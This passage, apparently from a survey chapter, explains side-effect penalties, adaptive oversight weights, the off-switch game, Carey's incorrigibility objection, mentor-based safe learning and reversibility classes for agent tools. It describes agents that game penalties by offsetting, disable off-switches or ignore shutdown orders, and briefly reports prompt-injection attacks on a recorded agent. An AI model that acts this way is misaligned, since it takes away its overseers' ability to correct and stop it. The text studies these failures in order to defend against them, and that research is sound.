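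The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for it. But this baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps being penalised for it. The agent can stop the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Agents with discounted relative reachability did this and scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

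Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline removes both incentives by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. It receives no penalty when the customer eats the meal. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in all three gridworlds.

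However, the stepwise baseline needs a forecast. An agent that puts a vase on a moving belt has not broken anything yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the damage is part of the next baseline. The designers therefore have to simulate what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, and compare the two futures. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe how this can fail when an agent leaves the house to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close it. People would want the agent to offset its action here by closing the door. Krakovna's later future-tasks method allows offsetting, but Lindner and colleagues think the problem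 is still unsolved.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when the comparison is a crash, so the agent can spill it without penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then somebody has to specify safe driving, and the penalty was meant to avoid that kind of work.

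### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats all states as equally important and needs a figure for every pair of them, which is impractical outside very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s for auxiliary goal i. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

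scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Here R is the stated reward and λ is the weight. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely reflects how strongly the designer suspects R is wrong. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing.

Suppose the robot is about to push a box from the wall into a corner. The auxiliary goals are to have the box at the far end of the wall, the robot at the door, and the box in this corner. If doing nothing leaves attainable utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the scale is their sum, 2.6. If pushing changes them to 0, 0.8 and 1, the penalty is 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 1 / 2.6, or about 0.26, in a task where the reward might be 1.

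The last 0.1 penalises the agent for becoming better at something, which seems odd. Turner and colleagues defend it with the case of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on decreases alone would not deter this. Penalising every change does, but it also discourages the agent from creating things that people would like. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent running a chemical plant that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide and has a reason not to use it.

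The forecast also matters in the off-switch example. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, γ is 0.996, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The simple formula therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for an action that changes the outcome by about 250. Comparing against what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing gives the right penalty.

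Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. None of the goals mentioned the side effects in the tests. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
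| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The results are better evidence about the choice of baseline and the treatment of increases than about the difference between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices. Their successful agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

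The most surprising result is that random goals work at all; five were enough in the test with the box. Turner and colleagues infer that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated, since a box stuck in a corner is a problem for any goal that involves moving it. This inference is plausible for boxes but less obvious for harms that don't affect the agent's abilities, such as revealing a customer's address.

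### SafeLife

Gridworlds have a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli pursued this research in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

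Their agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, which the agent could easily disrupt. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A SafeLife level has billions of states, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning Q-values for this goal. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

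They compared it with an agent that used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and had no penalty:

- In the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 28% of the side effects and earned more reward.
- In a building task with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less reward.
- In a building task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.
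- In the task of removing red cells, it caused about three-quarters of the side effects for a similar reward.

These results countered Wainwright and Eckersley's concern that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, at least for agents that have not learned to play perfectly. The method needed only slightly more computing, about eight GPU-hours per run instead of six. But the researchers tested most agents on the levels used to train them, and side effects tended to rise as more levels were added. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

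The paper also tests a cruder penalty, which penalises any difference from the starting state. It protected green cells better in two of the tasks where little else moved, but the agent got less reward, and in the task with random new cells it usually got none. One reason is that the cruder penalty applied even when the agent moved a crate that it could easily move back. Attainable utility preservation penalises such moves only slightly. The paper proves that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, an action that the agent can reverse in two steps changes attainable utility by at most 1.97, out of a possible 33.3. This penalty therefore reflects the time the agent would need to reverse an action,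 but not the money required or the harm that would remain for other people.

With a weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher weights it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting with a high weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. In the room with the box, any weight from about 11 to 67 worked, but only because the corner was worth barely more than the wall. If the corner had been worth 65 instead of 52, no weight would have made the robot choose the wall. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by trying eight weights and keeping the one with the best score, but that score included the designers' true preferences, and a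 designer who could calculate it would not need a penalty.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method for language-model agents. An agent that edits files or answers customers has no manageable list of states, and nobody can calculate its Q-values for a set of auxiliary goals. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, accepts scores from any source in place of Q-values, including smaller language models that act as overseers. It also replaces the fixed weight with one that changes after every action. Each step works as follows:

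1. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of them is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every action.
3. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the baseline action's score.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, and a tie goes to the baseline action.
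5. The system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes the weight to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size.

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, one full loss raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and each safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one full loss, so the weight is stable when one step in twenty is a full loss.

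Suppose an action has a usefulness of 8 and a penalty of 6, while the baseline action has a usefulness of 5. The agent takes the riskier action while 8 − 6λ > 5, or λ < 0.5. If λ is 0.45 and the action causes a loss, λ rises to 0.545. If the same choice keeps coming up, the agent takes the baseline action for the next ten steps, until λ drops below 0.5 again.

The method comes with a guarantee. Above some weight λ̄, the agent always takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, so the weight can't rise more than one step size beyond λ̄. Since every loss above the target pushes the weight up, this also limits the losses. From a starting weight λ₀, the average loss after n steps is at most

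α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

If λ̄ is 0.5 and the weight starts at 0, the limit is 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. If reports of losses arrive up to D steps late, the limit rises by D/n.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player often gains by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the one with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The test covered two games, each played ten times for 100 steps, with a starting weight of 0.

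| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. The 15% target did not reduce the reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. The 5% target reduced it by about 27% in both. These figures depend on the judgement of Sonnet 4.5, which counted the violations and so also determined the baseline action. The 0% in the first row is therefore guaranteed by the setup. The experiment also did not compare the method with simply asking the agent to behave well. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports that a sentence of ethical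 guidance in the prompt reduced an older language-model agent's violations without much changing its score.

A separate gridworld test shows the advantage of an adjustable weight more directly. An agent crosses a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. Overman and Bayati compared an agent with a fixed weight to one with an adjustable weight, matched so that both harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. In winter it explored almost twice as many squares as the fixed-weight agent, which often stood still unnecessarily. It also harmed more animals in winter, 55 compared with 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right tradeoff, because the harm per square was lower and the extra exploration earned more reward.

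The method has the same form as attainable utility preservation but doesn't necessarily penalise the same thing. The overseers in MACHIAVELLI scored actions for ethics, and their scores didn't measure what the player could still do afterwards. The method would discourage an agent from closing off possibilities only if at least one overseer judged reversibility, and the guarantee would cover closed-off possibilities only if the loss included them.

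### When one loss is permanent

A method that learns from losses must incur some first. If the earlier action with a usefulness of 8 always causes a loss, and the weight starts at 0, as it did in the MACHIAVELLI runs, the agent takes the action six times in a row before the weight passes 0.5. Later it settles into taking the action once every twenty steps, which is the 5% that the designers asked for. This may be acceptable if the action is sending a rude email, but not if it is deleting a firm's only copy of its customer records, because the first deletion can't be undone.

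Starting with a higher weight only postpones the loss. If the weight starts at 0.6, it falls by 0.005 a step, and the agent takes the harmful action on the 22nd step. If the target were 0%, the weight would never fall, but an agent that started at λ̄ would never do anything except the baseline action.

Scaling the losses is also difficult, because the guarantee requires them to be between 0 and 1. If every violation counts as 1, a deleted database counts the same as a rude email, and relative reachability was meant to fix this insensitivity to magnitude. If only the worst imaginable outcome counts as 1, ordinary mistakes barely change the weight.

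Overman and Bayati largely accept the objection. They write that their method controls a long-run rate, is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and should complement checks on individual actions. Their analysis also suggests a partial remedy, which is to set a minimum for the weight. To calculate it, designers need to know the greatest advantage in usefulness that a harmful action can have over the baseline action, and divide that by the smallest penalty that overseers would give to any harmful action. In the example the minimum is 3/6 = 0.5, and an agent whose weight never falls below that never takes the harmful action. But this amounts to a fixed weight again, and it fails if the overseers don't notice the danger. The designers could also count attempts that a gate has blocked as losses, so that the weight rises before anything is damaged. That seems the most promising use of the method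 for irreversible actions, although the gate would then provide most of the protection.

### Other work on language-model agents

Few researchers have applied an impact penalty in the strict sense to language-model agents. More often, they take reversibility into account in other ways. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed tool call a score from 0 to 1, based on whether a sequence of other calls could undo it, and blocks calls that score below 0.8. Under a penalty, an agent can still take an irreversible action if the benefits are large enough, but this rule blocks the action regardless of its benefits. Average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the two strongest models did worse at handling airline bookings and retail orders. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the rule prevented.

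Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models to ask before any destructive tool call. They used a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect, such as "read", "write" or "destructive". Their closest equivalent to a penalty was training that made specific bad calls less likely, but this added nothing to what the models learned from good examples alone. The models also asked much less often when given unfamiliar tools. Auxiliary goals were supposed to avoid this weakness by making the agent sensitive to side effects that nobody had listed.

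Labels can also miss the effect that matters. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) presents a benchmark in which reading something can permanently block a change the agent will need to make later. A system that checks only the calls that alter data would allow the read. An attainable-utility penalty would in principle catch the problem, because it depends on what the agent can still achieve rather than on the type of call. However, nobody has a practical way to calculate this penalty for such agents.

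Even a perfect calculation would measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. An agent that changes the password of a shared account and keeps the new one to itself locks out its colleagues but loses no options of its own. Several recent proposals therefore try to preserve or increase what people can do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing and coding assistant to complete only the predictable parts of a text, leaving the important design decisions to the person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) would reward an AI system for people's ability to attain a wide range of goals, and expects such a system to avoid irreversible changes and accept correction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its concern with preserving options as similar to that of impact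 measures. Unlike an impact penalty, its calculation depends on a model of how people behave, including what they expect of the AI system and of one another. A mistake in that model could lead the system to preserve options that people don't have or don't want.

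## Letting the agent defer to people while it is uncertain

An agent can be designed to let people decide for as long as it doesn't know what they want. Under an impact penalty, by contrast, the agent makes every decision itself and is penalized for closing off possibilities. An agent that aims to serve a person has a reason to wait for that person's yes or no, because it can learn something about its goal from the answer.

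Most agents have no reason to defer to people. An agent with a fixed goal gains from disabling its off-switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The tests of attainable utility include an example of this.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the problem with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It tries to maximise the human's benefit but has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows its value. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

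| Robot's move | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the robot values it at E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching itself off on the basis of the average alone, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

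E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is fairly confident in its action therefore does better by waiting.

In one period of the wholesaler's permission, U is 100 with probability 0.8 and −250 otherwise, in thousands of dollars, so acting at once is worth 30. Proposing the action to a manager who knows whether the agent is reliable is worth 80. The gain from deferring is 50, the same as the quasi-option value of the permission, because both measure how much more a later, informed choice is worth than an uninformed one. The only difference is that the wholesaler had to wait a period for the information, whereas in the game the manager already has it.

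The gain from deferring is also the smaller of the expected benefit in the good case, 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the expected loss in the bad case, 0.2 × 250 = 50. When acting looks worthwhile on average, the value of deferring is the expected loss it would prevent, which is Bernanke's bad news principle again.

All this holds only if the human's decision is related to U. If the manager decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 15, and the agent would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch used this way to lightning, which can also stop a robot but gives it no information about whether its action was good.

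### When to ask

Asking a question takes up somebody's time. If that time is worth c, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)] − c and not asking is worth max(E[U], 0), so the agent should ask when the gain from deferring is greater than c. The table shows the gain for different probabilities that the wholesaler's agent is reliable.

| Probability of being reliable | Best choice without asking | Value without asking | Value with an answer | Gain |
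|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | refuse | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | refuse | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.71 | refuse | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.80 | act | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.99 | act | 96.5 | 99 | 2.5 |

Asking a person is most valuable when acting and refusing look about equally good, but its value also depends on the stakes. If the possible loss were 2,500 instead of 250, the gain from asking at a probability of 0.99 would rise from 2.5 to 25. If the firm could repair the damage for 20, the gain at 0.80 would fall from 50 to 4. A low reversal cost is therefore a reason to let an agent act without asking, and a rule based on confidence alone would not account for it.

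Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same criticism of confidence thresholds and apply the rule to language-model agents. Their method weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the effort required of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where that effort was high. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that simulates how well it would do with and without an answer. It completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that picked the questions expected to yield the most information. Information alone is a poor guide because some answers would not change what the agent does, although *Proactive Service Agents* (2026)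 notes that it may still be polite to ask.

The person answering may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a rule for decisions in which all errors are equally bad. The agent should ask when its own chance of error is greater than the person's chance of error plus the burden of asking, measured relative to the harm of one error. The wholesaler's errors are not equally bad, but the calculation is similar. If the manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the gain from asking at a probability of 0.80 falls from 50 to 37, and it disappears once the manager is wrong about 38% of the time.

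A harder problem is that agents often don't recognise that they lack information. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that withholds some of the information coding agents need but lets them ask a person for help. Agents solved 80–90% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but the best solved about 30% when they had partial information and could ask. An agent that mistakenly assigns a probability of 0.99 to its reading of a request will conclude that a question isn't worth asking, even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

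### Why certainty removes the incentive

If the agent is certain of U, the two terms in the formula are equal and the agent gains nothing by deferring. Any chance that the human will make a mistake then makes deferring worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Even when it is well short of certain, an agent will defer only to very reliable people. At a probability of 0.99, the wholesaler's agent has no reason to defer if the manager is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time.

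Designers often replace a range of possible rewards with their average, which can also make an agent act as if it were certain. Using the average does no harm if the agent can never learn more about the reward. But an agent with an off switch can learn more, because the human's decision whether to use the switch is evidence about the reward. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for a planner that uses only average predictions. Two environments look identical to this planner, although in one of them the shorter route sometimes leads into a permanent trap. The planner makes the same choice in both, so it must lose time in at least one. Fisher found the same fault in cost-benefit analyses that used expected future benefits.

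Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is 99% likely to be reliable but its designers make it believe the chance is only 71%, it will give up as much as 71 to ask a question whose answer is worth 2.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

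The incentive also depends on the human knowing something that the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an agent who each see only part of the situation. An agent that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer. Obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, where the human is the only source of information about U. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. This dependence on the human's knowledge is a serious limitation for agents that are becoming better informed than their supervisors.

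### Carey's objection

The argument so far assumes that the agent's uncertainty covers the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error and the agent calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ and can learn about it from the human's orders. But both values it considers possible are positive, so it calculates that deferring gains it nothing, and it ignores an order to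 shut down. It therefore takes the risky action when θ is 1, losing 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever orders they give.

Carey then considers an agent whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound agent takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second and earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. This works only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the shutdown order applies. Rewarding the agent generously for shutting down doesn't help, because a sound agent would then shut itself down too. If the designers instead made the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent expected to earn by continuing, even a tiny benefit from avoiding shutdown, such as using its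 computing hardware for something else, would give the agent a reason to avoid it.

Earlier that year, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examined robots with wrong models of what people care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things that mattered to the human obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still ended up doing better than the robot that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers include too much rather than too little. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model, having learned from each order alone, would have led it to do the same. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something,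 and the robot should keep obeying. The test improved results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them in the long run when it was not.

Carey replies that such a test can't catch every error. Suppose the agent's model treats two different actions as one, and the agent always performs the worse of them. When the human repeatedly chooses the better one, the agent predicts every choice correctly, because its model doesn't distinguish the two, and so it passes the test. It then performs the worse action indefinitely, and if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

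Carey's own proposal is a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty, and that the agent has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks that researchers could probably describe such a system within CIRL. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt try to define the desired behaviour more directly. Their "shutdown instructability" requires an agent to follow shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them. They prove that an agent with this property avoids harming its user and leaves them in control, but their new algorithm for achieving it relies on concepts such as caution, which somebody still has to specify. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that agents also need incomplete preferences, which leave some outcomes unranked.

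Carey's objection seems decisive against relying on uncertainty alone, but deference is still useful. An agent that asks when a request is ambiguous will avoid many ordinary mistakes. It will not reliably ask before making a mistake its designers failed to imagine, and if that mistake is irreversible, correcting the model afterwards will not undo it.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

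The off-switch game models one decision, but an agent with a standing permission makes thousands and should need less help as it learns. Learning algorithms usually come with guarantees about regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the reward some reference policy would have received. Most of them keep regret low by trying every kind of behaviour and repeating what works.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why this fails. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can learn which is which only by trying one, after which it can't switch. Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment resets periodically or that the agent can always get back to where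 it was. Some definitions of regret even compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent stuck with low reward forever still counts as performing perfectly.

The agent can instead ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. The agent does not need to see any rewards, which is useful because people who have avoided a catastrophe don't usually know how likely it was.

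*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first considers an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus its own. The total risk has to shrink, not just the average, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely.

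Their first theorem shows that, without further restrictions on the mentor's policy, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent can't work out the correct action in one section from the answer in another, so it has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

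The positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other assumption is "local generalization": using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It asks the mentor at random steps and uses the answers to learn to predict what the mentor would do.
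2. At other steps, it predicts the mentor's action and looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks.

The first step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how harmful each one can be. As T grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero.

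The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently change which situations come next. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. It proves that a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor also guarantees nearly as much reward. Average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question again approach zero, but regret is measured against the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be reckless. For high-stakes uses, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe and suggests that, without one, it may be better not to use the system.

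The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, over a million steps this allows the following:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might need to ask far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of this growth and partly because it has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

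This approach avoids part of Carey's objection, because an agent that never calculates a reward can't get its sign wrong. The agent can still misjudge which situations are familiar. Two commands to delete a database may differ by one word, but one deletes a test copy and the other deletes the only copy of a firm's records. An agent that treats them as similar will apply the mentor's approval of the first to the second. Plaut and colleagues correctly answer that a good description of the two situations would place them far apart, but that description must already reflect which differences are dangerous.

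A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and losses can grow only gradually as situations become less familiar. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If situations keep coming from the same fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

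Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But they prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret will approach zero. An agent that does nothing doesn't learn what acting would have earned, and without a mentor it has no safe way to find out.

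## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Every firm that deploys an agent can list the tools it has given it, though few have a mentor whose policy the agent could learn or a reliable way to measure how familiar a situation is. Many engineers start from that list of tools and sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. They then require a person or a separate check to approve each irreversible action before the agent takes it. They don't have to estimate probabilities or losses, or change the agent.

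### Five classes and a default gate

*Can You Undo It?* (Two Much Labs, Singapore, November 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
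| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 automatically includes changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects. An action with several effects belongs to the class of its least reversible effect. The class also depends on who is acting. If an administrator can restore a deleted file but the agent can't, the deletion may be R1 for the administrator and R3 for the agent.

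A registry holds a recovery declaration for each tool. The declaration gives the tool's class, with reasons and evidence, and may also state what compensating for an action would take, how long the action can be undone, and rules for particular inputs. A tool starts in the class of the worst thing it can do, and a rule can lower the class only for a narrowly defined input. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it may call a function that changes something, so the first word alone isn't enough to class it as R0. A tool that isn't in the registry normally counts as R4.

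A firm can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If saving fails, the action keeps its original class. Saving a copy of a private file doesn't lower the class of a payment or a message.

The default gate requires approval for R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to any existing rules in the agent's software. The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It places 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and the other 88 in R1, R2 and R3. Only the 31 tools in R1 would therefore be handled differently under a much simpler rule that required approval for every change.

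### Checking the labels

MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data, can destroy anything or reaches the outside world. The study translated these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from its registry. Using the hints instead of the registry would have changed the gate's decision on 61 tools, letting through 20 it would otherwise have stopped and stopping 41 it would otherwise have let through. Ten tools that the registry places in R4 carried a read-only hint. The hints can't express R2.

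The registry's makers drafted its labels with AI assistance, so the comparison doesn't show which set of labels is right. One of the two authors then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but the reviewer rated only two tools R1. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. The review is also weak evidence, because the reviewer approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

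The classifier passed all 738 tests of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules. The tests show that the software applies the declarations consistently, but they don't check whether the declarations are true.

### Replaying recorded agent actions

The study also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where different gates would have stopped it. In 949 runs, the material the agent read contained instructions planted to hijack it. These attacks succeeded 47 times, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those cases.

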